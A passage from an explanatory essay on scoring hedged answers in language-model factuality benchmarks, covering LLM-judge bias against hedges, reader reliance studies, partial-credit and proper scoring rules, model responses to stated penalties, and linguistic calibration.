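| Grader | Right answers marked right, plain → hedged | Wrong answers marked wrong, plain → hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 46.8% → 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 67.9% → 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 85.3% → 89.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% → 88.5% | 91.7% → 88.5% |
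| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 82.1% → 88.6% |

Four of the five graders were more likely to mark an answer wrong if it contained a hedge. They seemed better at catching wrong answers only because they rejected more hedged answers in general. GPT-4 Turbo was slightly less likely to mark an answer wrong if it contained a hedge.

At these rates, grading by GPT-4o would give an accuracy of about 81% for the plain answers and 64% for the hedged ones, although both sets are right 84.4% of the time. With Llama 3 8B as the grader, the measured accuracy would drop from 88% to 42%. Expressions of certainty reduced the share of right answers that GPT-4o marked correct by only 1.5 points.

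Part of this might be reasonable confusion rather than prejudice. Many of the hedges were strong, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and the automated graders might have chosen "incorrect" because they had no option between that and "correct". But human graders faced the same choice and were about as accurate on hedged answers as on plain ones. Lee and colleagues gave them 100 of the items, with three graders for each version, and their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. The hedges did somewhat reduce agreement among the human graders, from 0.79 to 0.68 on Cohen's kappa.

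Graders that compare two answers have the same problem. A second test used 823 instructions, each with one correct and one incorrect response. GPT-4o picked the correct one 93.3% of the time when neither had a hedge, and 88.3% of the time when only the correct one did. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, which is worse than chance. Hedging can also reverse a ranking of models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's in 58.6% of comparisons. When Lee and colleagues added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, its win rate fell to 22.8%.

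They also tried different prompts. Some made the graders more reliable, but none solved the problem completely.

All five graders are now old. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on newer models, though it uses a different experiment. It starts with pairs of responses for which human preferences were already recorded. A model rewrote the worse response to sound more assertive and the better one to sound less so, changing as little else as possible. Another model then removed pairs where the rewriting had changed which response was better, leaving 351. The test measures the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting.

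The older GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 35.3% of its correct verdicts. Among models released in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 5.9%, Kimi K2 9.0%, o4-mini 10.3%, DeepSeek-R1 11.6% and the small Qwen3-8B 17.7%. Models trained specifically as judges weren't necessarily better, and one of them, Prometheus 7B, lost 68.4%.

The bias seems to be smaller in stronger models, but it seems to persist. For the best judges, the true effect may be smaller than measured, because rewriting a response can also change a verdict at random. Across the 12 biases that Zhou and colleagues tested, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts changed from right to wrong, and 291 changed from wrong to right. The judges also had no reference answer, so tone could affect their verdicts more than it would in a benchmark like SimpleQA. These results may not hold for the frontier models of late 2026. An evaluator who uses one can easily check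 by grading the same answers with and without "I'm not sure, but" and comparing the scores.

### What readers do with hedged answers

A reader may understand a hedge and still act on the answer, or may ignore a correct answer because of the hedge. Several experiments have measured these effects directly.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer, depending on the words that introduced it. These are some of the results from *Relying on the Unreliable*:

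| Opening words | Reliance |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

None of the phrases with "not sure" and "maybe" got above 8%, while nearly all the positive ones got well over half. At least for these phrases, admitting doubt seems to have caused a sharp drop rather than a gradual one.

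The smaller differences are less reliable. Every figure is a multiple of four, which would fit about 25 judgements per phrase, so the difference between 84% and 88% could be a single judgement. The gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" is larger and harder to explain, since the phrases seem to mean the same thing. That is a good reason not to assign numbers to hedges by intuition.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether hedges help people reach the right answer. In a pre-registered experiment, 404 participants answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person doubt, as in "I'm not sure, but...", participants were less confident in the engine, agreed with it less often, and answered more accurately. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy improved because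 participants accepted fewer of the engine's wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

Impersonal doubt, as in "It's not clear, but...", had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. Impersonal hedges may still have some effect, but the result suggests that an evaluator shouldn't assume two hedges protect readers equally just because they express the same degree of doubt.

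Readers also draw conclusions from answers without hedges. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in them after reading the models' explanations. People generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. Steyvers calls the difference between what models know and what people think they know the "calibration gap" (UC Irvine announcement, 2025). There was also a "discrimination gap", meaning that people were worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones.

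Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of the explanations to the model's confidence. Hedges can therefore give readers real information if they vary with the model's confidence.

The result about length is a problem for any fixed table of hedges. If longer explanations make people more confident, "I think it was Paris" may well sound surer after three paragraphs of fluent explanation than it does alone. The lexicon can't capture this effect because its sentences about neighbours and movies are only one line long.

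### How much a hedge should soften the penalty

Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is proportional to the confidence it conveys, with the full penalty for an unhedged error. (Other formulas are possible, and some create better incentives.) In Wark's survey, most of the analysts' figures for "probably" lay between 50% and 90%, so "It was probably Paris", if wrong, should receive between 0.5 and 0.9 of the full penalty, depending on the reader. For "possibly", the range was 10% to 80%. Setting the penalty at exactly 0.43 for "possibly" and 0.47 for "might" would be more precise than the words are. A few broad bands, like Kent's, are about as precise as the evidence allows.

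"I think" probably belongs in one of the higher bands. If ordinary readers interpret it roughly as the analysts interpreted "believe", it conveys about 70% confidence and should reduce the penalty by only about 30%. This is a guess about chatbot users, because "we believe" is something of a technical term in intelligence reports. By this estimate, treating "I think it was Paris" as an abstention would be much too generous.

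The case for leniency is stronger for the wrong answer "I'm not sure, maybe it's Paris". People relied on it 4% of the time, compared with 88% for "I'm sure it's Paris". If the penalty were based on reliance instead of conveyed confidence, it would be about a twentieth of the penalty for "I'm sure it's Paris", and "I'm pretty sure it's Paris" would get about three-fifths of that penalty. But the same reliance rates apply to right answers. People will hardly ever rely on "I'm not sure, maybe it's Rome" either, so it does them little good and shouldn't earn much credit.

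A wrong claim should receive some penalty even when it is strongly hedged. Kim's participants still accepted some wrong medical answers after reading "I'm not sure, but...". Where such mistakes are dangerous, an evaluator could reasonably set a minimum penalty that applies however the claim is worded.

Graders should score an unhedged claim as a full assertion, even if the model had unstated doubts. If a model is 55% confident and writes only "Paris", readers can't tell that it was unsure, and Steyvers' results suggest that they will tend to trust the answer too much.

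Grader bias can also penalize the same hedge twice. If a scoring rule deliberately gives a hedged right answer 0.7 points instead of 1, and GPT-4o as the grader accepts only 73.7% of such answers, they will earn 0.52 points on average. A model whose hedges reflect real uncertainty then loses nearly half its credit on these answers, although the rule was meant to deduct only 30%.

The simplest protection is to have different graders judge correctness and confidence. One grader sees the answer without the hedge and decides whether "Rome" is right. Another sees the wording with the city blanked out ("I think it was ___") and rates how confident it sounds. The first grader then can't be put off by the hedge, and the second can't be influenced by knowing that the city is wrong. This doesn't work for answers such as "either Paris or Rome", where the doubt is part of the content.

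Models could also give a number along with a hedge word. Budescu's volunteers understood "likely" better when a numerical range appeared beside it, and a grader has much less to interpret in "probably Paris, about 75%" than in "probably Paris".

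## Scoring rules that give hedged claims partial credit

A model never gains anything by saying "I think", however unsure it is, if the hedge reduces the credit for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one by the same proportion. Such a rule seems fair because if readers take "I think" to mean about 70% confidence, the hedged claim gets 70% of the usual credit or penalty. The reason it fails to reward hedging is easiest to see by starting with rules that don't take hedges into account.

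### When answering beats abstaining

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *p* points and an abstention scores 0. If a model's answer has probability *q* of being right, answering earns on average

*q* − *p*(1 − *q*).

The expected score from answering is above 0 when *q* > *p*/(1 + *p*). With a penalty of 1, as in the AA-Omniscience index, answering improves the expected score when confidence is above 50%. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. With no penalty, guessing improves the expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being correct.

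The points themselves can vary without changing the threshold. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, shows that any sensible set of payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions comes down to one number:

(abstention − wrong) / (right − wrong).

A penalty of 3 for a wrong answer is equivalent to a rule with no penalty that gives 0.75 points for abstaining. Under both rules, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

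SimpleQA's F-score has no explicit penalty, but it does have a threshold. Suppose a model has *c* right answers, *i* wrong answers and *n* abstentions, with one question left. If it abstains, its score is

2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n* + 1).

If it answers, the denominator grows by 2 whether the answer is right or wrong, while the numerator grows by 2 only if it is right. The expected score is therefore

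(2*c* + 2*q*) / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n* + 2).

Wei and colleagues showed that the second score is always higher when *q* is ½, so a model should guess whenever it is at least 50% sure. Solving for *q* shows that the exact threshold is half the score the model would get by abstaining. For o1-preview, which had the best F-score in the original results (44.8%), guessing was worthwhile above about 22% confidence. An F-score can't exceed 100%, so the threshold can't exceed 50%, and an evaluator who wants models to abstain at 60% confidence needs a different rule.

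An explicit penalty solves this, but someone has to choose its size. With the penalty of 9 that Wei and colleagues use as an example, a model scores above zero only if it gets more than 90% of its attempted questions right, and the best model they tested got 47% right.

### Telling the model the threshold

A model can adjust to a penalty only if it is told the penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore proposed in 2025 that each question include a "confidence target" *t*, with instructions to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident. The instructions would also explain that a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the same threshold formula solved for the penalty, so a target of 75% means a penalty of 3. (The paper prints 2, which corresponds to a target of 67%.) A target of 0 gives ordinary accuracy grading, and the instructions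 can then ask for a best guess.

India's JEE and NEET entrance exams, for example, deduct points for wrong answers and tell candidates so in advance, as did earlier versions of the American SAT.

Ideally the penalty would match the harm a wrong answer does, but that harm varies with the question and the user. Kalai and colleagues argue that even an arbitrary target is fair if the prompt states it, because one model can then adapt to it and do best at every penalty. If the target is secret, a model that guesses more does best at some penalties and one that guesses less does best at others. Kalai and colleagues also want the targets added to popular benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, because a separate hallucination benchmark has little influence if the others still reward guessing.

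A model that adapts in this way has what they call "behavioral calibration", meaning it gives the most useful response in which it is at least *t* confident. Evaluators can test for this by comparing accuracy and error rates at different values of *t*, without asking the model for a probability. The definition allows vaguer answers, such as a season instead of an exact date, when *t* is high.

However, the proposal has no score for a hedged answer such as "I think it was Paris". Kalai and colleagues call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy" because it ignores degrees of uncertainty and the size of errors, but they defend it as an improvement on having only two categories. They also mention hedging and asking questions as ways to signal uncertainty, but don't propose points for either.

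### Adding a payoff for hedged answers

Let a hedged answer earn *a* points if it is right and lose *b* points if it is wrong, where *a* is less than 1 and *b* is less than *p*. Its expected score is

*aq* − *b*(1 − *q*),

so hedging beats abstaining when

*q* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

Dropping the hedge gains another 1 − *a* points if the answer is right and loses another *p* − *b* if it is wrong. A plain claim therefore beats a hedged one when (1 − *a*)*q* > (*p* − *b*)(1 − *q*), which gives

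*q* > (*p* − *b*) / ((1 − *a*) + (*p* − *b*)).

Hedging is the best choice between these two thresholds, provided the first is lower than the second. That requires *b*/*a* < (*p* − *b*)/(1 − *a*), which simplifies to

*b* < *ap*.

In other words, a hedge has to reduce the penalty by a larger proportion than it reduces the credit. The rule with 70% of the penalty and 70% of the credit fails this test because *b* equals *ap*. Both thresholds are then *p*/(1 + *p*), so a model should abstain below that point and make a plain claim above it.

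Now take a penalty of 3, with *a* and *b* both equal to 0.6. Hedging beats abstaining above 0.6/1.2, or 50%, and a plain claim beats hedging above 2.4/2.8, or about 86%. These are the expected scores at four levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Plain claim | Hedged claim | Abstention | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1.80 | −0.24 | 0 | Abstain |
| 60% | −0.60 | 0.12 | 0 | Hedge |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0 | Hedge |
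| 95% | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0 | Plain claim |

Without the hedged option, the model would abstain at confidence levels up to 75% and make plain claims above that. The hedge therefore replaces some abstentions and some of the less certain plain claims.

Small changes in *a* and *b* can have large effects. The penalty for a plain error is 3 in every row of this table:

| Hedged and right | Hedged and wrong | Confidence at which hedging is best |
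|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.6 | 50% to 86% |
| 0.9 | −2.1 | 70% to 90% |
| 0.7 | −2.1 | Never |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0% to 88% |
| 1 | −1.5 | 60% to 100% |

In the fourth row, *b* is 0, so a hedged guess can't lose points and a model should never abstain. Even a model that is only 2% sure of Paris gains 0.012 points on average by writing "I think it was Paris". TruthfulQA's product of truth and informativeness favors hedged guesses slightly more, since it scores a hedged falsehood above "I have no comment". In the last row, a hedged right answer scores as much as a plain one, so a plain claim is never the better choice.

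An evaluator can also begin with the thresholds and work out the points. This is easiest with odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If hedging should begin at odds *l* and end at odds *u*, then

*a* = (*u* − *p*) / (*u* − *l*) and *b* = *la*.

Suppose *p* is 3 and "I think" should be the best choice when confidence is between 70% and 90%. The odds at those limits are 7/3 and 9, so *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 2.1. A wrong "I think" then gets 70% of the usual penalty, as in the rule that failed, but a right one gets 90% of the usual credit.

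### Scoring a stated probability

One hedged option treats a model that is 55% sure the same as one that is 80% sure. If the model states a probability *r*, the score can depend on it. The obvious method is to multiply both the credit and the penalty by *r*, but the expected score is then

*r* × (*q* − *p*(1 − *q*)).

If the part in brackets is positive, the model should report 100%, and if it is negative, the model should report 0%. No report in between ever scores higher, so the rule rewards exaggeration. This extends the 70% rule to every level of confidence.

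Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The two best-known proper rules are the Brier score (Brier, 1950) and the logarithmic score. Ravikumar notes that both are strictly proper, meaning that any other report has a worse expected score.

The Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. The expected score is

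*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on what the model reports. The first term is smallest, at 0, when *r* equals *q*, so the model scores best by reporting its confidence honestly.

The logarithmic score is ln *r* if the claim is true and ln(1 − *r*) if it is false. Here higher is better, and 0 is the maximum. The expected score is

*q* ln *r* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *r*).

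Its slope as *r* changes is *q*/*r* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*), which is positive when *r* is below *q* and negative when *r* is above *q*, so the score again peaks at *r* = *q*.

The two differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes:

| Stated confidence | Brier, if right | Brier, if wrong | Logarithmic, if right | Logarithmic, if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
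| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | −∞ |

A single wrong answer at 100% confidence gives a model an average logarithmic score of minus infinity, whatever else it gets right. An evaluator who uses this score therefore has to assign unhedged claims a probability below 100%, perhaps 95% or 99%.

Neither score is a complete measure of factuality, because both reward accurate doubt as much as knowledge. A model that answered every question with "Paris, 0% sure" would have a perfect Brier score as long as the answer was never Paris. One remedy is to give a point for a right answer and then subtract the Brier score. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *r*)² and a wrong one loses *r*², for an expected score of

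*q*² − (*r* − *q*)².

Reporting its true confidence still gives a model the highest expected score, and a model now also scores higher when it can answer more questions correctly. An abstention counts as a report of 0% confidence and scores 0. A guess honestly reported at 10% confidence scores 0.01 on average, so guessing is still very slightly better than abstaining, provided the model reports its low confidence.

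### Hedge words as coarse probabilities

A model doesn't have to write "70% sure" for this to work. An evaluator can assign a probability to each of a few hedges and tell the model what they are. For example, "possibly" could stand for 50% and "I think" for 70%, in line with the most common answers for "possibly" and "believe" in Wark's survey of intelligence analysts. The rule that subtracts the Brier score from a point for correctness then gives these payoffs:

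| Response | Counts as | If right | If wrong | Best choice when confidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0% | 0 | 0 | Below 25% |
| "Possibly Paris" | 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 25% to 60% |
| "I think it was Paris" | 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 60% to 85% |
| "It was Paris" | 100% | 1 | −1 | Above 85% |

Each boundary is halfway between two neighbouring probabilities. A model loses the square of the difference between its confidence and the probability assigned to the phrase it uses, so it should choose the closest phrase. A model that is 62% sure and says "I think" loses only 0.0064 points compared with stating 62%, so three or four levels are enough for scoring purposes.

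The weakness of this approach is that readers may interpret hedges differently from the evaluator. The analysts disagreed widely about what "possibly" means, so a model can score well under the evaluator's definition and still mislead people who have never seen that definition. Using hedges that readers agree on, such as "probably", would reduce this problem.

### Fixed discounts or proper rules?

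A fixed discount is simpler than a proper scoring rule. The grader only has to decide whether an answer is plain, hedged or an abstention, and anyone can recalculate the score with different point values. A proper scoring rule needs a probability for every claim, either from the model or from a judge who rates the wording.

In its QIMG-7 benchmark, *Trust Before Fusion* gives a supported answer 1 point, a partially supported one 0.5, an "uncertain" one 0.25 and an unsupported one 0. A hedged answer that falls in the "uncertain" category earns 0.25 whether its guess is right or wrong, so it scores like an abstention under a rule with a 25% threshold. Leaving partially supported answers aside, a system should hedge only if a plain answer has less than a 25% chance of being right. Most people would want a much higher threshold for "I think".

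The choice of judge also affects scores more than the discount does. Seven judges scored the same 512 outputs, and their averages for the best method overall ranged from 0.47 to 0.76, a gap larger than the credit for an "uncertain" label. The ranking of methods varied less from judge to judge, so the benchmark is better for comparing methods than for measuring how good any of them is.

Graders can misjudge an answer's correctness or its hedge. Mistakes about correctness do more damage when penalties are high. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions had problems such as ambiguous wording or conflicting sources. If these problems led the grader to reject 3% of answers from a model that was always right and never hedged, the model's average score would be 0.94 with a penalty of 1, 0.88 with a penalty of 3 and 0.70 with a penalty of 9. With a penalty above about 32,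 the model would score higher by abstaining on every question. The logarithmic score has the same weakness, since a confident model can lose several points on one faulty reference answer.

Misreading a hedge affects the two kinds of rule differently. With a fixed discount, a grader can take "I think" to mean 60% or 80% without changing the score, as long as the answer counts as hedged. But if the grader misses the hedge, the penalty in the worked example rises from 0.6 to 3. Under a proper rule, a small misreading changes the score only a little. For example, reading "I think" as 80% instead of 70% raises the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.49 to 0.64.

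Both kinds of rule require a decision about stakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later *Nature* version of the 2025 paper, point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. The choice can decide which model comes first. Ravikumar rescored SimpleQA's original results with penalties of 1 and 2:

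| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with penalty 1 (rank) | Score with penalty 2 (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 (1st) | −53.5 (5th) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | −7.2 (2nd) | −43.3 (3rd) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | −13.6 (4th) | −32.9 (1st) |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 (6th) | −83.4 (6th) |

Claude 3 Sonnet moves into first place by declining three-quarters of the questions, and a model that declined all of them would outscore every model under both penalties. The models weren't told about either penalty, so the table shows how well their default behavior scores under each one, not how well each model could have done. Ravikumar recommends publishing scores for a range of thresholds so that users can find the ranking that fits how serious a wrong answer would be for them.

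The Brier-based rule makes this choice implicitly, since its penalty for a plain error is 1. It is equivalent to an average over thresholds. Suppose a rule with threshold *t* gives 1 − *t* points for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence *r* exceeds *t*. Averaging the points over every threshold from 0% to 100% and doubling the result gives exactly the Brier-based payoffs, 1 − (1 − *r*)² for a right answer and −*r*² for a wrong one.

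An evaluator who cares only about thresholds above 50% can average over those instead. After rescaling so that a right plain claim earns 1 point, a right answer at confidence *r* earns 8*r* − 4*r*² − 3 and a wrong one earns 1 − 4*r*². A wrong plain claim now loses 3 points. If "I think" is set at 70%, it earns 0.64 when right and loses 0.96 when wrong, and it is the best choice for a model whose confidence is between 60% and 85%. The evaluator can publish these two scores as a fixed discount for "I think". This is probably the best compromise for a benchmark with only a few recognised hedges, because graders need only labels and the scoring still rewards honesty.

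Ravikumar would report the proper score separately, beside the main score and the abstention rate. The proper score would cover only the questions a model answers, which makes it difficult to compare models. A model that answers only when it is sure will look better calibrated for that reason alone.

Some evidence also suggests that a proper rule is not always the best way to train a model to abstain. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained small models on competition mathematics. Some received 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. Another received a Brier-style reward for stating its confidence, and the researchers counted it as abstaining whenever that confidence was below the threshold. The two approaches did equally well when the evaluation did not penalize errors, but training with fixed penalties produced better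 scores when it did, especially when the penalty was high. However, the evaluation compared only answering and abstaining, so it gave no credit for the stated confidence, which might still have been useful to a reader.

### Do models respond to stated penalties?

All these thresholds describe what a model should do to maximise its score. In early tests, models did this poorly when the prompt gave them the rules.

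Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions with an "I don't know" option. The prompts either stated no penalty for a wrong answer, or stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and asked the model to maximise its expected score. No model abstained on any of the 1,273 medical exam questions at any penalty, although between 6% and 36% of the answers were wrong. With a penalty of 100, even a 6% error rate gives an average score of about −5 per question, while abstaining on every question would have scored 0.

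On graduate-level science questions, where the models were less accurate, some models did abstain more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-Chat's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. Both models still answered most questions at a penalty of 100, although answering is then worthwhile only above 99% confidence.

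The models sometimes reached the right decision but didn't follow it. On an ambiguous arithmetic problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 noted the risk, wrote that "I don't know" was the safest response, and then gave a wrong number. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that training which rewards any answer over none creates a habit that instructions can't override. In their own training on mathematics, a penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but right answers also fell, from 88.5% to 62.9%. A single model trained to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt did so only weakly.

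Somewhat newer models do better. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The prompts described the threshold as partial credit for abstaining, such as 75% of a point. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at 75% and 90%, each would still have scored higher by abstaining on every question, so they were overconfident.

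The same experiment shows how stating the stakes changes which safeguards developers have reason to adopt. The researchers tried a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, this reduced errors but lowered the score. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised the score at every threshold. At a threshold of 0%, where the model shouldn't abstain, the model chose the better of its two answers instead.

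Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried to get more out of the prompt. Their method asks a model for its confidence, states the payoffs and adds five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main test, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4, which implies a threshold of 70%. These are the results on PopQA, a benchmark with many questions about obscure subjects:

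| Model | Questions answered, ordinary prompt → I-CALM | Wrong answers among those given, ordinary prompt → I-CALM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% → 56% | 53% → 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% → 71% | 44% → 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% → 45% | 68% → 52% |

A calibrated model that answered only above 70% confidence would be wrong less than 30% of the time. None of the three models did that well, though Gemini came close. I-CALM also did worse than a simpler method on GPT-5 mini. When Zong and colleagues ranked the model's answers by stated confidence and kept the same number as I-CALM, 32% were wrong, compared with 36% under I-CALM.

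Each part of the prompt affected the results. Without the payoffs, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong. Without the request for confidence, it answered only 25% and withheld many answers that would have been right. The principles made its abstentions more frequent and more accurate.

GPT-5 mini was far more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should raise the confidence threshold for answering from 70% to over 99%, so a model that followed the payoffs would have stopped answering almost entirely. Kalai and colleagues found little difference between the two ways of stating a rule, but their check was small. Until there is better evidence, stating the credit for abstaining seems safer.

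None of these experiments offered points for a hedged answer, but I-CALM's design gives some idea of what hedges could add. Whenever a model abstained, Zong and colleagues asked for its best guess anyway. Their figures imply that about a fifth of GPT-5 mini's withheld guesses were right, which is too few to justify "I think" for all of them under any of the rules with a sensible penalty. The more confident guesses might have justified a "possibly", but the model would have had to follow two or three thresholds at once, and most models so far have struggled to follow even one.

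## Checking hedges against the facts

To find out whether a model uses "I think" properly, an evaluator has to collect many claims that the model hedged this way and count how many are true. One false "I think it was Paris" doesn't show that the hedge was wrong.

Checking hedges against the facts tests linguistic calibration, the match between the confidence a model expresses in ordinary words and its chance of being right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A partial-credit rule deducts points for each hedged falsehood, whereas a calibration score penalizes hedged falsehoods only when there are too many at one level of confidence.

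### How to score a set of claims

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A grader marks each claim true or false, ignoring the hedge.
2. The evaluator sorts the claims into groups by expressed confidence, using a number for each hedge (from a survey of readers, for instance).
3. For each group, the evaluator works out the gap between that number and the share of claims that are true.
4. The evaluator averages the gaps, giving each group a weight equal to its share of all the claims.

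The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE. With *N* claims in total and *n* in a given group, it is

ECE = sum over groups of (*n* / *N*) × |share true − expressed confidence|.

A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. Suppose a model makes 200 claims, and the evaluator takes "I think" to mean 70% and "possibly" to mean 50%:

| Wording | Counts as | Claims | True | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
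| Plain | 100% | 100 | 85 | 85% | 15 points |
| "I think" | 70% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0 points |
| "Possibly" | 50% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 20 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 20, or 11.5 points. The 18 false "I think" claims add nothing to it, because that wording led readers to expect 18 false claims out of 60. The 15 false plain claims raise the ECE, and so does the excess doubt in the "possibly" group, where readers would expect 20 false claims but only 12 are false. ECE treats too much doubt and too little doubt alike, so an evaluator who worries mainly about misleading people should report the two separately.

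If the model had put "I think" in front of its 15 false plain claims, a benchmark that counts hedged errors as "not attempted" would no longer count them as errors. Here they would move into the "I think" group, which would then have 42 true claims out of 75, or 56%. That group would be 14 points off, and the ECE would fall only to 9.25 points. The choice of hedge also affects the score. If the model had used "possibly" instead, the "possibly" group would have 28 true claims out of 55, or 51%, and the ECE would fall to about 0.25 points.

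The score compares a model's wording with the facts, not with the model's confidence. If a model assigns 90% probability to claims that are mostly false, the score penalizes it for writing "almost certainly", even though that wording accurately reflects its confidence.

### Why small groups mislead

Even a perfectly calibrated model will rarely get exactly 70% of its "I think" claims right. If there are only 10 of them, there is a 15% chance that five or fewer are true. This table shows what luck alone does to a group of claims that each have a 70% chance of being true:

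| Claims in the group | Where the share true will fall about 95% of the time | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% to 90% | 11 points |
| 100 | 61% to 79% | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 67% to 73% | 1 point |

These gaps don't cancel out across groups, because ECE ignores their direction. A perfectly calibrated model with about ten claims per group could easily get an ECE of 10 points, nearly as bad as the model in the example above. The problem is worse for a model that uses many different hedges, because its claims are split into smaller groups. Merging hedges into three or four broad levels reduces this error.

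The table also assumes that the claims are independent, but claims from one long answer often aren't. If a model confuses two people with the same name, most of its biography will be wrong. An evaluator therefore learns much less from fifty claims in one biography than from fifty claims in fifty biographies.

### Matching a chatbot's wording to its chance of being right

Mielke, Szlam and colleagues at Facebook introduced the term "linguistic calibration" for chatbots in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2020). They tested BlenderBot, a chatbot built for casual conversation, on trivia questions. It was right only about 5% of the time but sounded confident in nearly 30% of its answers.

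Their remedy had two parts. The first was a "calibrator", a small network they trained on 50,000 questions to estimate, from the chatbot's internal states, the probability that its answer was right. The second was a version of the chatbot that could restate an answer at a requested level of confidence. In their first attempt at this version, changing the tone often changed the answer too, and only 57% of correct answers stayed correct when restated confidently. Training the chatbot to take its original answer into account raised this to 88%.

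If the calibrator put an answer's chance of being right above 37.5%, the chatbot stated it confidently, and otherwise it expressed doubt. For example, a garron is a small, sturdy horse, but the original chatbot stated that it was a type of lizard. The new version replied, "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of lizard." SimpleQA's grader would mark both answers incorrect, but the second would get a better calibration score.

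The share of confident answers that were right rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, while overall accuracy barely changed. The chatbot did this by sounding confident much less often, in 72 of 3,793 answers, down from 1,062. These figures imply that confident errors fell from about 917 to 44, and confident correct answers from about 145 to 28. That seems worthwhile for such a weak model, although a confident answer was still more likely to be wrong than right.

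Mielke and colleagues also tried calibrators that were given less information. One that used only the chatbot's representation of the question did almost as well as the full version, apparently because some kinds of question, such as those beginning with "who", are harder than others. A model can thus hedge accurately based only on how hard the question is, without assessing the specific answer it gives.

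The same comparison shows how a tiny group can distort a score. Besides ECE, the researchers reported the largest gap in any of 20 groups. The question-only calibrator had the lowest ECE, at 0.6 points, but its largest gap was 72.5 points. Gaps this large usually came from a group containing a single wrong answer that the calibrator had rated as likely to be right.

Three annotators found the chatbot's confidence harder to judge than its accuracy. All three agreed on whether the answer was right in 94% of cases, but they agreed on how confident it sounded in only 44%. Many answers had the form "I don't know, but I know that...", which fits more than one level of confidence.

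### Calibrating a whole paragraph through its reader

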